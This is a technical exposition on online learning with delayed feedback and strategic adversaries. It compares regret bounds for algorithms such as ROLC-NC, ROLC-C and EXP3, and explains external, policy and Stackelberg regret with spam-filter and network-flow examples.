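$$\langle g_{t-\tau}, A_{t-\tau} - A^*\rangle \le \frac{\|A_t - A^*\|^2 - \|A_{t+1} - A^*\|^2}{2\eta} + \frac{\eta Q^2}{2} + \langle g_{t-\tau}, A_{t-\tau} - A_t\rangle .$$

The last term comes from using stale gradients. The model takes at most $\tau$ steps between the two rounds, and each step has length at most $\eta Q$, so the term is at most $\tau\eta Q^2$. Li and colleagues bound the gradient steps and the projections separately and get $2\tau\eta Q^2$.

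It remains to add up the inequality for all $T$ gradients. The last $\tau$ labels arrive after the game has ended, so the proof lets the algorithm run on for $\tau$ imaginary rounds to use them. The distances cancel, apart from the first, whose square is at most $4Z^2$, and the last, which only helps. The result is

$$\text{Regret}_T \le \frac{2Z^2}{\eta} + \left(\tfrac{1}{2} + 2\tau\right)\eta Q^2 T,$$

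and the chosen step size makes the two terms equal. With the smaller estimate of the stale-gradient term and a slightly larger step size, the factor $\sqrt{1+4\tau}$ improves to $\sqrt{1+2\tau}$.

With $Q = Z = 1$ and 100,000 rounds, the theorem limits regret per round to about 0.006 if labels arrive immediately, 0.04 if they are 10 rounds late, and 0.28 if they are 500 rounds late.

### The proof never uses the observation lag

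The argument does not depend on the lag $\xi$, because the attacker's only influence is the choice of $\hat x_t$, which the proof treats as fixed once it arrives. As with ordinary gradient descent, the bound therefore holds whether or not the attacker knows $A_t$, so it covers clairvoyant generators, for whom $\xi = 0$. It also covers an attacker who changes features without following the best-response formula, sets the labels or knows the whole future stream, as long as the gradients stay within $Q$.

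Li and colleagues note that ROLC-NC can run when $\xi = 0$, but write that guaranteeing sub-linear regret then requires more information. Their own theorem already gives that guarantee for regret as they define it, with the benchmark tested on the features that arrived. The extra information is instead useful for lowering the response-aware cost, which is the goal of ROLC-C, their algorithm for clairvoyant generators.

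A shorter lag can hurt the learner even if its regret does not increase. An attacker who sees the current model may find alterations to the data that raise both the learner's loss and the benchmark's loss, and regret measures only the difference between them.

Manipulation also affects the bound through $Q$, because larger features produce larger gradients. Suppose a flow has 100 features, each between −1 and 1, and $Z = 1$. With four classes and hinge loss, $Q$ is about 35 for unaltered flows. With $b = (1, 2, 4, 8)$ and $\gamma_g = 0.8$, the best response can lengthen the feature vector from 10 to nearly 16, which raises $Q$ to about 55. At $\tau = 10$ and 100,000 rounds, the bound is then about 2.2 per round. The all-zero matrix has a hinge loss of 3 on every sample, so a learner that never updated it would have a regret of at most 3 per round. The bound would fall to 0.1 only after about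 50 million rounds. The theorem establishes that regret per round tends to zero, but for realistic features its constants are so large that the bound is not very informative for a run of 100,000 flows.

### What late labels cost

Langford, Smola and Zinkevich (2009) had studied the same update rule in *Slow Learners are Fast*, as a way to train one model on many processor cores at once. If $n$ cores take turns to update a shared model, each gradient is $n - 1$ steps old when a core applies it. They proved a regret bound proportional to $\sqrt{\tau T}$ and explicitly allowed an adversary to choose the losses in response to the learner's earlier models. Their constant is about 1.4 times that of Li and colleagues, and their proof, unlike Li and colleagues', doesn't fully account for the projections between the two rounds. Neither version of the ROLC-NC paper cites work on delayed feedback.

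No algorithm can avoid regret that grows with $\sqrt{\tau}$ in the worst case. Langford and colleagues consider an adversary who sends identical samples in bursts, each ending before the learner can use its first label. The learner then faces a game with fewer rounds, in which every mistake counts many times. Combining this with Orabona's lower bound for deterministic learners with immediate feedback gives a regret of at least $\frac{\sqrt 2}{2} QZ\sqrt{(\tau + 1)T}$. A sender could produce such bursts by opening many similar flows before the network has finished inspecting the first. Ordinary traffic can have a similar effect, since emails about the same holiday or political event tend to arrive together.

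The oldest method for delayed feedback has a better guarantee than ROLC-NC. According to Orabona, Weinberger and Ordentlich proposed in 2002 to run $\tau + 1$ separate learners in turn. Each learner plays every $(\tau+1)$th round, so it receives the label from its last round before it plays again. Each has a regret of at most $2QZ\sqrt{T/(\tau+1)}$, so their total regret is at most $2QZ\sqrt{(\tau+1)T}$. For long delays, this total is half the bound for ROLC-NC.

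| Regret per round, with $Q = Z = 1$ and $T = 100{,}000$ | $\tau = 0$ | $\tau = 10$ | $\tau = 500$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROLC-NC, published bound | 0.006 | 0.040 | 0.28 |
| ROLC-NC, tighter estimate and larger step | 0.006 | 0.029 | 0.20 |
| $\tau + 1$ separate learners | 0.006 | 0.021 | 0.14 |
| Lower bound, deterministic learners | 0.002 | 0.007 | 0.05 |

Separate learners have a smaller bound, but they aren't necessarily the better choice in practice. Each one trains on only a fraction of the data, and Qiu, Esposito and Zhang (2025) report in *Exploiting Curvature in Online Convex Optimization with Delayed Feedback* that the method requires a lot of computation and performs poorly in experiments.

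For delays of more than a few rounds, the ROLC-NC bound per round is close to $4QZ\sqrt{\tau/T}$, which depends on the delay only as a share of the whole run. Both $\tau$ and $T$ count rounds, so for a fixed delay and running time in seconds, a busier network increases both in the same proportion and the bound stays about the same. Li and colleagues mention BlindBox, a system that inspects encrypted traffic and needs minutes for each new connection. If labels arrive two minutes late and $Q = Z = 1$, the bound reaches 0.04 after about two weeks.

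### Labels that arrive at different times

In practice some labels take longer to arrive than others. The extended version of the paper adds an algorithm, ROLC-NC-D, for the case where the label from round $t$ arrives after $\tau_t$ rounds and the learner doesn't know $\tau_t$ beforehand. In each round the learner collects the labels that have just arrived, computes the gradient for each at the model that made the original prediction, and takes one step against the sum of these gradients. If no label has arrived, it keeps the current model.

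Let $\tau_{\max}$ be the longest delay and $D_T$ the sum of all the delays. Li and colleagues prove that

$$\text{Regret}_T \le 2QZ\sqrt{T\tau_{\max} + 4D_T} + O(1),$$

where $O(1)$ stands for an amount that doesn't grow with $T$. In one of their experiments the delays are random, between 0 and 20 rounds. With $Q = Z = 1$ and 100,000 rounds, the main term is then about 0.049 per round, compared with 0.040 for a constant delay of 10.

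The formula can't be right when there is no delay, because both terms under the root are then zero and regret would stay bounded, which contradicts the lower bound for immediate feedback. The error comes from the proof's assumption that at most $\tau_{\max}$ labels arrive in any one round. The correct limit is $\tau_{\max} + 1$, because a label with no delay can arrive together with late ones.

The proof doesn't need such a limit, because it adds up arrivals over all rounds. Each label arrives only once, so the total is at most $T$. Replacing $T\tau_{\max}$ with $T$ corrects the bound when there is no delay and makes it agree with the bound for constant delay.

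The correction matters most when a few labels are very late. Suppose that among 100,000 labels, one takes 50,000 rounds to arrive and the rest take 10. With $Q = Z = 1$, the published bound is about 1.4 per round, while the corrected one is about 0.04. The published step size also depends on $\tau_{\max}$, so the single late label makes every step about 34 times smaller than it needs to be. An attacker who can delay one label could therefore slow down all learning.

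Quanrud and Khashabi (2015) had already shown that the regret bound for plain gradient descent need not depend on the longest delay. Their bound is of order $\sqrt{D}$, where $D$ is the sum of the delays, counted so that $D = T$ when every label arrives immediately. The bound holds even if an adversary chooses the delays.

The remaining assumption in the ROLC-NC-D theorem is that all but a bounded number of labels arrive before the end. Each missing label can increase regret by as much as $2QZ$. If 1% of labels never arrive, the bound rises by 0.02 per round with $Q = Z = 1$, and this increase doesn't shrink as the run gets longer. Some systems lose far more labels. In his foreword to Orabona's textbook, Nicolò Cesa-Bianchi gives the example of a spam filter that gets user feedback only on the emails that reach the inbox. The theorem doesn't apply to such a filter because it never gets labels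 for the emails it blocks.

### Assumptions that make delay cheaper

The penalty $\gamma_c\|A\|^2$ gives Li and colleagues' cost more structure than their theorem uses. It makes the cost strongly convex, which means that the cost curves upwards at least as fast as a fixed quadratic function. The strength of this curvature is $\lambda = 2\gamma_c$, or 0.2 at their default setting. Langford and colleagues prove that for such costs, delayed gradient descent with steps that shrink like $1/t$ has a regret of at most

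$$2\lambda\tau Z^2 + \left(\tfrac12 + \tau\right)\frac{Q^2}{\lambda}\,(1 + \tau + \ln T).$$

With $Q = Z = 1$, $\tau = 10$ and 100,000 rounds, this bound is about 0.012 per round, less than a third of the ROLC-NC bound. But it grows with $Q^2$ and, for long delays, with $\tau^2$. It rises to about 13 per round at $\tau = 500$, and to about 36 at $\tau = 10$ with the more realistic $Q = 55$. The general bound is much better in both cases.

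Qiu and colleagues removed the need to choose between the two kinds of bound, up to constants. Their algorithm picks the model that minimises the sum of the linearised past losses plus a penalty for distance from all its earlier models. Its regret is of order

$$\frac{Q^2}{\lambda}\left(\ln T + \min\{\sigma_{\max}\ln T,\ \sqrt{D_T}\}\right),$$

where $\sigma_{\max}$ is the largest number of labels outstanding at any one time. This number can be far smaller than the longest delay. In the example with one label 50,000 rounds late and the others 10 rounds late, no more than 11 labels are ever outstanding. Earlier bounds for strongly convex costs used the longest delay instead, and a single lost label could make them useless.

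Delay also adds less regret when the data are random, because a late gradient then resembles the one still missing. Langford and colleagues prove a bound of order $\tau^2\ln T + \sqrt{T}$ for independent random samples and smooth losses, which include cross-entropy but not hinge loss. *Online Learning with Local Permutations and Delayed Feedback* (2017) gives the order for random data as $\sqrt{T} + \tau$, compared with $\sqrt{\tau T}$ against an adversary. At 100,000 rounds and a delay of 500, these come to about 800 and 7,100. The lower figure doesn't apply to malicious flows, even if their true features are random, because the altered features depend on the learner's model, which depends on earlier samples.

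The more recent *A Reduction from Delayed to Immediate Feedback for Online Convex Optimization* (Ryabchenko, Attias and Roy, 2026) puts predictions and label arrivals on a single timeline and analyses the learner in the order in which labels arrive. Regret then splits into the regret the learner would have without delay and a drift term, which measures how far the model moves while a label is outstanding. The resulting regret bound has the optimal order $\sqrt{D_T} + \sqrt{T}$, and the learner doesn't need to know the delays or the length of the run in advance, whereas ROLC-NC-D needs the total and the longest delay to set its step size.

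A result by Ryabchenko and colleagues also tightens the ROLC-NC-D bound. They show that the number of labels that arrive between a prediction and its own label, summed over all predictions, exactly equals the total delay. Li and colleagues' proof bounds the same sum by twice the total delay, so $4D_T$ can become $2D_T$.

Ryabchenko and colleagues also let the learner give up on very late labels. Each abandoned label adds a constant to regret, but its delay no longer counts toward the total. If 100 labels out of 100,000 are 50,000 rounds late and the rest are 10 rounds late, the delay term falls from about 2,450 to about 1,100, ignoring constant factors.

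The analysis assumes an oblivious adversary, but its bounds for gradient-based methods also hold against an adaptive one. These methods make no random choices, so an oblivious adversary could have fixed the same losses and delays in advance.

All these methods assume that the learner can track every sample still waiting for a label. *Capacity-Constrained Online Convex Optimization with Delayed Feedback* (2026) drops this assumption and limits the number of rounds the learner can track at once. The learner loses feedback from untracked rounds, just as a network that can hold only a limited number of flows for inspection would lose feedback on the rest. In that paper, "clairvoyant" refers to the learner, not the attacker, and means knowing at the start of a round how long the feedback will take.

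## Two ways to compute regret when the attacker reacts

The bound for ROLC-NC applies to external regret, which is computed using the benchmark classifier's loss on the samples the attacker sent to the learner. Policy regret and Stackelberg regret instead use the benchmark's loss on the samples the attacker would have sent in response to the benchmark.

### The formulas

Let $z_t(w_1,\dots,w_t)$ be the sample, with its label, that arrives in round $t$ if the learner has used the models $w_1,\dots,w_t$. An oblivious adversary sends the same sample whatever the models were. A non-clairvoyant generator responds to $w_{t-\xi}$, and a clairvoyant one to $w_t$. The learner's total loss is

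$$\text{Loss}_T = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \ell\big(w_t;\, z_t(w_1,\dots,w_t)\big).$$

The three kinds of regret subtract different benchmarks from this total:

$$\text{External regret} = \text{Loss}_T - \min_u \sum_{t=1}^{T} \ell\big(u;\, z_t(w_1,\dots,w_t)\big)$$

$$\text{Policy regret} = \text{Loss}_T - \min_u \sum_{t=1}^{T} \ell\big(u;\, z_t(u,\dots,u)\big)$$

$$\text{Stackelberg regret} = \text{Loss}_T - \min_u \sum_{t=1}^{T} \ell\big(u;\, z_t(u)\big)$$

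For a spam filter, external regret is the number of mistakes the provider would have avoided if the best fixed filter had judged the mail that actually arrived. Policy regret is the number it would have avoided by using the best fixed filter from the first day, with spammers adapting to that filter instead. Stackelberg regret is policy regret when spammers respond only to the filter in use in the current round. The name comes from Stackelberg games, in which a leader commits to a move and a follower sees it before responding.

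Against an oblivious adversary, all three are equal. Against an adaptive one, the provider can compute only external regret from its archive, because the archive doesn't contain the mail that spammers would have written to get past a different filter.

### A comparison with an impossible play

Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012), in *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary*, object that external regret has no clear meaning when the adversary reacts to the learner. Its benchmark is the loss a single fixed model would have had on data the adversary chose in response to the models the learner actually used. No learner could have made the adversary react to models other than the ones it used, so it is unclear why matching this loss should be a goal.

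Such a benchmark can be misleading. Suppose a seller has a single item, and the first buyer offers one cent. If the seller accepts, a second buyer comes and offers a dollar, but if the seller refuses, nobody else comes. The seller can never earn more than a cent, yet after accepting appears to have lost 99 cents by not waiting for the dollar. The same problem affects competitive ratios, which divide a learner's earnings by the most it could have earned with hindsight. *Reinforcement Learning for Online Resource Allocation Against an Adaptive Adversary* (2026) proves that when requests depend on earlier decisions, there are two-period problems in which this ratio is arbitrarily close to zero for every policy.

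Arora, Dekel and Tewari also point out that because regret is a difference, a learner can lower it by increasing its competitors' losses. Suppose that one setting of a spam filter provokes spammers into sending, from the next day on, only mail that every available filter misjudges. A provider that keeps this setting is then wrong about every message, but its external regret stops growing because any other filter would have been wrong about the same messages.

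*Policy Regret in Repeated Games* (Arora, Dinitz and colleagues, 2018) describes a small game in which a worse strategy has lower external regret than a better one. The game uses rewards instead of losses. If the learner's previous two choices differ, the reward is 0 whatever it chooses next. If they agree, the learner gets 1/2 for repeating them and 1 for switching. A learner that always repeats the same choice earns 1/2 per round, which no strategy beats in the long run. Its external regret is still $T/2$, because given its past choices, a switch would have earned 1 in every round. A learner that alternates between two options earns nothing but has no external regret.

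The 2018 paper uses this game to argue that no learner can keep both external and policy regret low. The game as described doesn't establish that, because a learner that plays each option twice in a row also earns 1/2 per round and has neither kind of regret. Another example, with two spam filters, shows that low external regret and low policy regret can be incompatible.

### Adversaries that never forget

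Policy regret makes a fairer comparison, but Arora, Dekel and Tewari prove that no learner can guarantee sub-linear policy regret against every adaptive adversary. The proof takes a few lines. Suppose the learner has $N$ options. The adversary knows the algorithm, so it can find the option $y$ that the learner is least likely to choose in round 1, which has probability at most $1/N$. It charges nothing in round 1. In every later round it charges 1 if the learner's first choice was anything other than $y$, and 0 if it was $y$. The learner's expected loss is then at least

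$$\left(1 - \tfrac{1}{N}\right)(T-1),$$

whereas using $y$ throughout would have cost nothing. Policy regret is therefore linear in $T$. External regret is zero, because from round 2 onwards every option has the same loss.

(The original proof punishes a single first choice, which the learner makes with some probability $p$, and gets a policy regret of about $pT$. Punishing all first choices but one gives a larger bound.)

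The learner has to make its decisive choice before it has any information, and it can't undo that choice. An adversary can also cause linear policy regret without permanent punishment. EXP3 adapts the exponentially weighted forecaster to bandit feedback, where the learner sees only the loss of the option it picked. Arora, Dekel and Tewari consider an adversary that simulates EXP3 and gives each option a loss equal to EXP3's current probability of picking it. Favoured options get higher losses, so the probabilities even out, and with two options EXP3 loses about 1/2 per round. If the learner had used a single option throughout, the simulated EXP3 would have recorded losses for that option and lowered its probability, which would have reduced the option's loss.

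### Adversaries with a short memory

An adversary is $m$-memory-bounded if its behaviour depends only on the learner's current choice and the $m$ choices before it. An oblivious adversary has a memory of zero. An adversary that penalizes switching options needs a memory of one round. Li and colleagues' non-clairvoyant generator has a memory equal to the observation lag $\xi$.

Against such adversaries, the learner can keep each choice long enough for the adversary to forget the previous one. Arora, Dekel and Tewari turn this into a general method:

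1. Divide the $T$ rounds into batches of $B$ rounds, with $B > m$.
2. At the start of a batch, ask an ordinary bandit algorithm for an option, and use it for the whole batch.
3. At the end, report the average loss over the batch to the algorithm as if it were the loss of a single round.

Let $R(J)$ be a bound on the algorithm's ordinary regret over $J$ rounds, with losses between 0 and 1. The algorithm plays $T/B$ rounds, each of which stands for $B$ real ones, so this part of the regret is at most $B\,R(T/B)$. Its benchmark uses some fixed option $u$ for a whole batch. From round $m+1$ of the batch onwards, the adversary remembers only $u$ and behaves as if the learner had used $u$ from the beginning. In the first $m$ rounds the loss can differ by at most 1 per round, which adds $m$ for each batch. An incomplete batch at the end adds at most $B$. Altogether,

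$$\text{Policy regret} \le B\,R\!\left(\frac{T}{B}\right) + \frac{mT}{B} + B.$$

If $R(J) = cJ^q$, longer batches increase the first term and reduce the second. Choosing $B = c^{-1/(2-q)}\,T^{(1-q)/(2-q)}$ gives

$$\text{Policy regret} \le (m+1)\,c^{1/(2-q)}\,T^{1/(2-q)} + B.$$

Ordinary regret of order $T^q$ therefore becomes policy regret of order $T^{1/(2-q)}$, so $\sqrt{T}$ becomes $T^{2/3}$.

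EXP3 with $k$ options has ordinary regret of at most $\sqrt{7kT\ln k}$, which is about 0.003 per round for two options and a million rounds. Against an adversary with a memory of one round, the method uses batches of 47 rounds, and the bound on policy regret is about 0.043 per round. With the same batches, a memory of ten rounds raises the bound to 0.23. A learner that knows the memory is ten rounds long can instead use batches of about 345 rounds, which lowers the bound to 0.09.

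The method also works for classifiers with continuous weights, using a bandit version of gradient descent, provided the losses are convex. The policy regret bound is then of order $T^{4/5}$, but its constants are large. With ten weights, an allowed set of diameter 2, losses that change by at most 1 per unit of distance and a memory of one round, the bound falls below 1 per round only after about a trillion rounds.

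Arora, Dekel and Tewari didn't know whether $T^{2/3}$ was the best possible order. According to Arora, Dinitz and colleagues, a 2014 lower bound settled this for bandit feedback by showing that some adversaries force a policy regret of order $T^{2/3}$ even though they react only by adding a loss when the learner switches actions.

The method requires an algorithm that judges each option only by the losses it incurred while using that option. ROLC-NC doesn't qualify because its gradients show how a slightly different model would have done on the samples that arrived, and those samples were responses to the model in use. Longer batches wouldn't solve this, since they would only give the attacker time to catch up with the current model.

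### Longer memories and smoother reactions

Policy regret compares the learner with a fixed choice, which is a weak standard in games where a good strategy reacts to the opponent. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, tit-for-tat cooperates first and then copies the opponent's last move. *Regret Minimization with Adaptive Opponents in Repeated Games* (Liu, Ozdaglar and colleagues, 2026) gives payoffs under which two tit-for-tat players earn 0.6 each per round, while two players who minimise external regret end up defecting and earn 0.2 each. Tit-for-tat has linear external regret because external regret treats the opponent's moves as fixed, and defecting would have earned more against an opponent who kept cooperating.

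In Liu and colleagues' "repeated policy regret", the benchmark can be a strategy that reacts to the history and changes over time. Sub-linear regret is then possible only if the benchmark changes slowly and neither it nor the opponents remember everything. Even limiting memory to one round isn't enough, because players can encode older events in their latest moves. Liu and colleagues instead assume that the influence of past events fades exponentially. If the opponents also change their strategies slowly, one of the paper's algorithms achieves sub-linear regret.

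A learner can achieve lower policy regret when the opponent's reactions follow a stable pattern. *Minimax-Optimal Policy Regret in Partially Observable Markov Games* (Arora, 2026) studies opponents with bounded memory who react by a fixed rule that depends smoothly on the learner's policy. The learner estimates this rule from data and commits to one policy for a long stretch, which it ends early if the data contradict its estimate. Its policy regret is of order $\sqrt{T}$, ignoring logarithms, and a lower bound shows that this order is optimal. The length of the opponent's memory affects only a term that grows with $\log T$. The $T^{2/3}$ lower bound doesn't apply here because it assumes an adversary that can vary the losses arbitrarily from round to round.

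### Two filters and four groups of senders

Chen, Liu and Podimata (2020), in *Learning Strategy-Aware Linear Classifiers*, show that low external regret and low Stackelberg regret can exclude each other. Emails have two features, and senders can move theirs by a distance of at most 0.1 to get a message accepted. They see the filter first, and the true label doesn't change. The provider has two linear filters, $h$ and $h'$. Each email comes from one of four groups, and the crosses mark the provider's mistakes:

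| Group | Share of mail | $h$ on mail written for $h$ | $h'$ on mail written for $h'$ | $h$ on mail written for $h'$ | $h'$ on mail written for $h$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spam that can fool either filter with a small change | 5% | × | × | | |
| Spam that $h$ accepts unaltered and $h'$ accepts after a small change | 15% | × | × | × | |
| Legitimate mail that $h'$ always blocks | 5% | | × | | × |
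| Legitimate mail that $h$ accepts only after a small change | 75% | | | × | |
| Expected loss | | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.90 | 0.05 |

The 0.90 comes mostly from legitimate senders whose mail falls just short of the standard set by $h$. They adjust their messages and get through when $h$ is in use, but have no reason to adjust them when $h'$ is in use, so $h$ looks terrible on the archived mail. The filter $h'$ looks excellent on mail written for $h$ because the spam in it isn't designed to fool $h'$.

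Suppose the provider uses $h$ in $n$ of the $T$ rounds and $h'$ in the others. Its expected loss is $0.2n + 0.25(T-n)$. On the archived mail, $h'$ is always the better fixed filter, with a loss of $0.05n + 0.25(T-n)$. If senders react, the better fixed filter is $h$, with a loss of $0.2T$. Subtracting gives

$$\text{External regret} = 0.15\,n, \qquad \text{Stackelberg regret} = 0.05\,(T-n).$$

Every use of $h$ adds to external regret, and every use of $h'$ adds to Stackelberg regret. To keep external regret sub-linear, the provider must use $h'$ in almost every round, which makes Stackelberg regret close to $0.05T$. To keep Stackelberg regret sub-linear, it must use $h$ in almost every round, which makes external regret close to $0.15T$. Over 10,000 emails, a provider that always uses $h'$ has zero external regret but makes about 2,500 mistakes, 500 more than if it had always used $h$.

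A provider can find the better filter by ignoring how the filter not in use would have performed on archived mail. If it runs EXP3 on the two filters, it judges each one by the mistakes that filter makes on mail written in response to it. These senders respond only to the current model, so their memory is zero and EXP3 needs no batches. EXP3's bound of $\sqrt{7kT\ln k}$ therefore applies directly to Stackelberg regret, which is at most about 3,100 mistakes in a million emails, compared with 50,000 for always using $h'$.

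The disadvantage is that EXP3 has to try every filter. With 1,024 filters, its bound over a million emails is about 223,000, while the exponentially weighted forecaster's bound on external regret is about 1,900. Chen and colleagues' algorithm, GRINDER, targets Stackelberg regret but infers some of the untried filters' losses from the limit on how far senders can move.

### Gradient descent and a gradual response

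The same conflict arises with smooth costs and gradual responses. For example, suppose a filter gives weight $a$ to digital signatures, and legitimate senders sign more of their mail when the weight is higher. The amount of signing is $r = 1 + a/4$, and the filter's cost is

$$\frac{a^2}{2} - ra.$$

The filter benefits from signatures on legitimate mail, but a large weight carries a penalty.

Gradient descent on the observed data treats $r$ as fixed, so its gradient is $a - r$. Substituting the response gives $\tfrac34 a - 1$, which is zero at $a = 4/3$. With step size $\eta$, the distance from $4/3$ shrinks by a factor of $1 - \tfrac34\eta$ in each round. If the response is taken into account from the start, the cost becomes

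$$\frac{a^2}{2} - \left(1 + \frac{a}{4}\right)a = \frac{a^2}{4} - a,$$

which is lowest at $a = 2$. The cost there is $-1$, compared with $-8/9$ at $a = 4/3$, so gradient descent ends up losing $1/9$ per round. Its gradient omits the benefit of the extra signing that a larger weight would bring about.

The regret bound for gradient descent still holds. At $a = 4/3$ the observed amount of signing is also $4/3$, and no other weight would have had a lower loss on that data, so external regret stops growing. A learner that uses the better weight $a = 2$ observes $r = 3/2$. On that data, the weight $3/2$ would have had a loss lower by $1/8$ per round, so gradient descent would move towards it. Gradient descent with small steps still settles at $4/3$ if senders observe the weight with a lag and respond to an old one.

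*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) studies this problem for any model that influences the data it is later used on. A model is performatively stable if no other model has a lower loss on the data that the first model produces. It is performatively optimal if it has the lowest loss when each model is evaluated on the data it would produce. In the example, $4/3$ is stable and $2$ is optimal. When the influence comes from senders who best-respond, the optimal model is the leader's best move in the Stackelberg game.

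Perdomo and colleagues also show that repeated retraining converges to a unique stable model if $\varepsilon < \gamma/\beta$, where $\varepsilon$ is the largest shift in the data per unit change in the model, $\gamma$ is the curvature of the cost in the model, and $\beta$ is the rate at which the gradient changes with the data. In the example, $\varepsilon = 1/4$ and $\gamma = \beta = 1$, and retraining from $a = 0$ gives 1, 1.25, 1.3125 and so on towards $4/3$. If the cost changes by at most $L_z$ per unit change in the data, a stable model and an optimal one are at most $2L_z\varepsilon/\gamma$ apart. For weights between 0 and 2, this bound is 1 and the actual distance is $2/3$.

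A stable model can be much worse than this. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic, 2021) gives an example of the same form but without the constant part of the response. With $r = \tfrac34 a$, the cost after the response is $-a^2/4$. Each retraining multiplies the weight by $3/4$, so the weight converges to $a = 0$, where the cost is highest. If the weight may lie between $-2$ and $2$, the cost per round at $0$ is 1 higher than at either extreme. With a range from $-10$ to $10$, it is 25 higher.

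Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, prove that low external regret guarantees stability in an average sense, however the data respond. Suppose a deterministic online learner runs for $T$ rounds, and a mixture picks one of the models it used at random. On the data that these models produce, the mixture's expected loss exceeds that of any fixed model by at most $\text{Regret}_T/T$. This follows because the regret bound holds even if each sample depends on the current model, and the differences between the observed losses and their expected values average out to zero.

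The mixture is necessary because a single stable model may not exist. For example, suppose the outcome is 0 if the model predicts more than $1/2$, and 1 otherwise. If the learner retrains only on the latest outcome, its predictions alternate between 0 and 1 forever. If it retrains on all past outcomes under squared loss, its predictions approach $1/2$ and the mixture of its models becomes stable.

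Farina and Perdomo extend the result to data that depend on the whole history of models, which includes attackers with an outdated view of the model. So even when attackers react, a sub-linear bound on external regret means that no fixed model would have done noticeably better on the data the provider received. Some fixed model may still have done noticeably better if we account for how attackers would have reacted to it, and Farina and Perdomo leave open which conditions on the attackers' response make stable models optimal.

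### When external regret is enough

External regret is the right measure if the learner's choice doesn't affect the samples. For example, a spammer who sends the same campaign to thousands of providers won't rewrite it because one small provider changes its filter, so that provider can fairly test filters on archived mail.

It is also sufficient if every response is the worst one possible for the model it answers. Chen and colleagues call such games purely adversarial. In them, a benchmark model $u$ does at least as badly on samples written for $u$ as on samples written for the learner's models, so

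$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} \ell\big(u;\, z_t(u)\big) \ge \sum_{t=1}^{T} \ell\big(u;\, z_t(w_t)\big).$$

Stackelberg regret is therefore no greater than external regret, and a learner with low external regret has low Stackelberg regret too. (Chen and colleagues prove this inequality but state the implication the wrong way round.)

Hostile senders don't always meet this condition. Suppose the filter rewards a feature and senders suppress it, so that $r = 1 - a/4$ in the smooth example. Gradient descent then settles at $a = 0.8$, while the response-aware optimum is $a = 2/3$. Senders suppress the feature less when its weight is smaller, so they respond more mildly to $2/3$ than to 0.8, and the game isn't purely adversarial. The gap is only $1/75$ per round, compared with $1/9$ when the response helps the learner. Li and colleagues' generators also alter features more when the weights are larger, so they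 generally don't meet the condition either.

Opponents who pursue their own interests and adapt slowly are another favourable case. Arora, Dinitz and colleagues prove that if two players in a repeated game both use stable algorithms with low external regret, they also have low policy regret. An algorithm is stable if changing the last $m$ moves it has seen would hardly change its play. EXP3 and the exponentially weighted forecaster are both stable. But the policy regret in this theorem replaces only the learner's last $m$ choices, where $m$ must be small compared with $\sqrt{T}$. The guarantee can therefore cover a spammer's reaction over the following week but not a slow adaptation over the following year.

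## Attackers who see the current model

For clairvoyant generators, Li and colleagues designed a separate algorithm, ROLC-C, which accounts for the fact that a different model would have led to a different manipulation. It needs information about the senders that ROLC-NC does not need. The theorem for ROLC-C is stated for external regret, but the proof bounds Stackelberg regret.

### The response-aware cost

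With an observation lag of zero, the generator's best response uses the current model:

$$\hat x_t = x_t - \frac{1}{2\gamma_g} A_t b .$$

Substituting this into the learner's cost gives the response-aware cost of a matrix $A$ in a malicious round:

$$C^{(m)}(A) = \text{loss}\left(A^\top x_t - \frac{1}{2\gamma_g} A^\top A\, b,\; y_t\right) + \gamma_c \|A\|^2 .$$

In a normal round, $C^{(n)}(A)$ is the same but without the term in $A^\top A\,b$. That term makes large weights risky, because doubling all the weights doubles the part of each score that comes from the true features but quadruples the part that comes from the manipulation.

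The earlier example had a flow of class 2 with features $(1, 1.5)$, where $b = (1,2)$ and $\gamma_g = 0.8$. Suppose the learner can change only the weight $w$ that multiplies the second feature in class 2's score. The generator then sends $0.375$ and $1.5 - 1.25w$, so class 1 scores 0.375 and class 2 scores $w(1.5 - 1.25w)$. Leaving out the penalty on weights, the hinge loss is

$$1.375 - 1.5w + 1.25w^2,$$

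which is lowest at $w = 0.6$. There class 2 scores 0.45 and the learner classifies the flow correctly.

At $w = 1$ the learner receives a second feature of 0.25. If it treats this feature as fixed, as ROLC-NC does, a larger weight looks better because it would raise class 2's score. But raising the weight to 1.2 would lead the generator to reduce the feature to zero. The response-aware cost has a slope of $+1$ at $w = 1$, so gradient descent on it correctly lowers the weight.

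### ROLC-C, step by step

ROLC-C starts like ROLC-NC. From round $\tau + 1$ onwards it does the following in every round $t$:

1. Commit to $A_t$, observe $\hat x_t$ and predict a class.
2. Receive the label from round $t - \tau$, together with a flag that says whether that round was normal or malicious.
3. If it was normal, take the features as they arrived and compute the gradient of $C^{(n)}$ at $A_{t-\tau}$.
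4. If it was malicious, undo the manipulation by setting $x_{t-\tau} = \hat x_{t-\tau} + A_{t-\tau} b/(2\gamma_g)$, and compute the gradient of $C^{(m)}$ at $A_{t-\tau}$.
5. Take a step of size $\eta$ against this gradient from the current model, and project the result onto the allowed set.

The learner can skip the reconstruction in step 4. Let $p$ be the vector of slopes of the loss with respect to the scores. Differentiating $C^{(m)}$ and collecting terms gives, for a malicious round,

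$$\hat x\, p^\top + 2\gamma_c A \;-\; \frac{1}{2\gamma_g} A\,p\,b^\top .$$

The true features no longer appear in the expression. The first two terms are ROLC-NC's gradient, and the last corrects for the generator's response. ROLC-NC is therefore the same algorithm with every flag set to "normal".

### What the learner has to know

ROLC-C needs the generators' preferences $b$, the weight $\gamma_g$ of their manipulation cost, and the flag. The generators' response depends on $b$ and $\gamma_g$ only through $b/\gamma_g$, so four numbers are enough to describe both when there are four classes. The learner also needs the relative cost of changing each feature, because Li and colleagues rescale the features to make these costs equal.

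The flag is the hardest of these to obtain. Li and colleagues assume that it arrives with the true label, but knowing that a flow is a bulk download doesn't reveal whether the sender altered its packet timings. The problem disappears if only one class has a reason to cheat. *Strategic Classification from Revealed Preferences* (Dong, Roth and colleagues, 2017) assumes that spammers manipulate their mail and legitimate senders don't, so the label also serves as the flag. In the network experiments, by contrast, any class of flow can be malicious.

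In the one-weight example, a learner that misses half the flags settles at $w = 0.8$ instead of 0.6. It still classifies the flow correctly, but by a smaller margin. False alarms also do harm, because they make the learner correct for responses that never happened.

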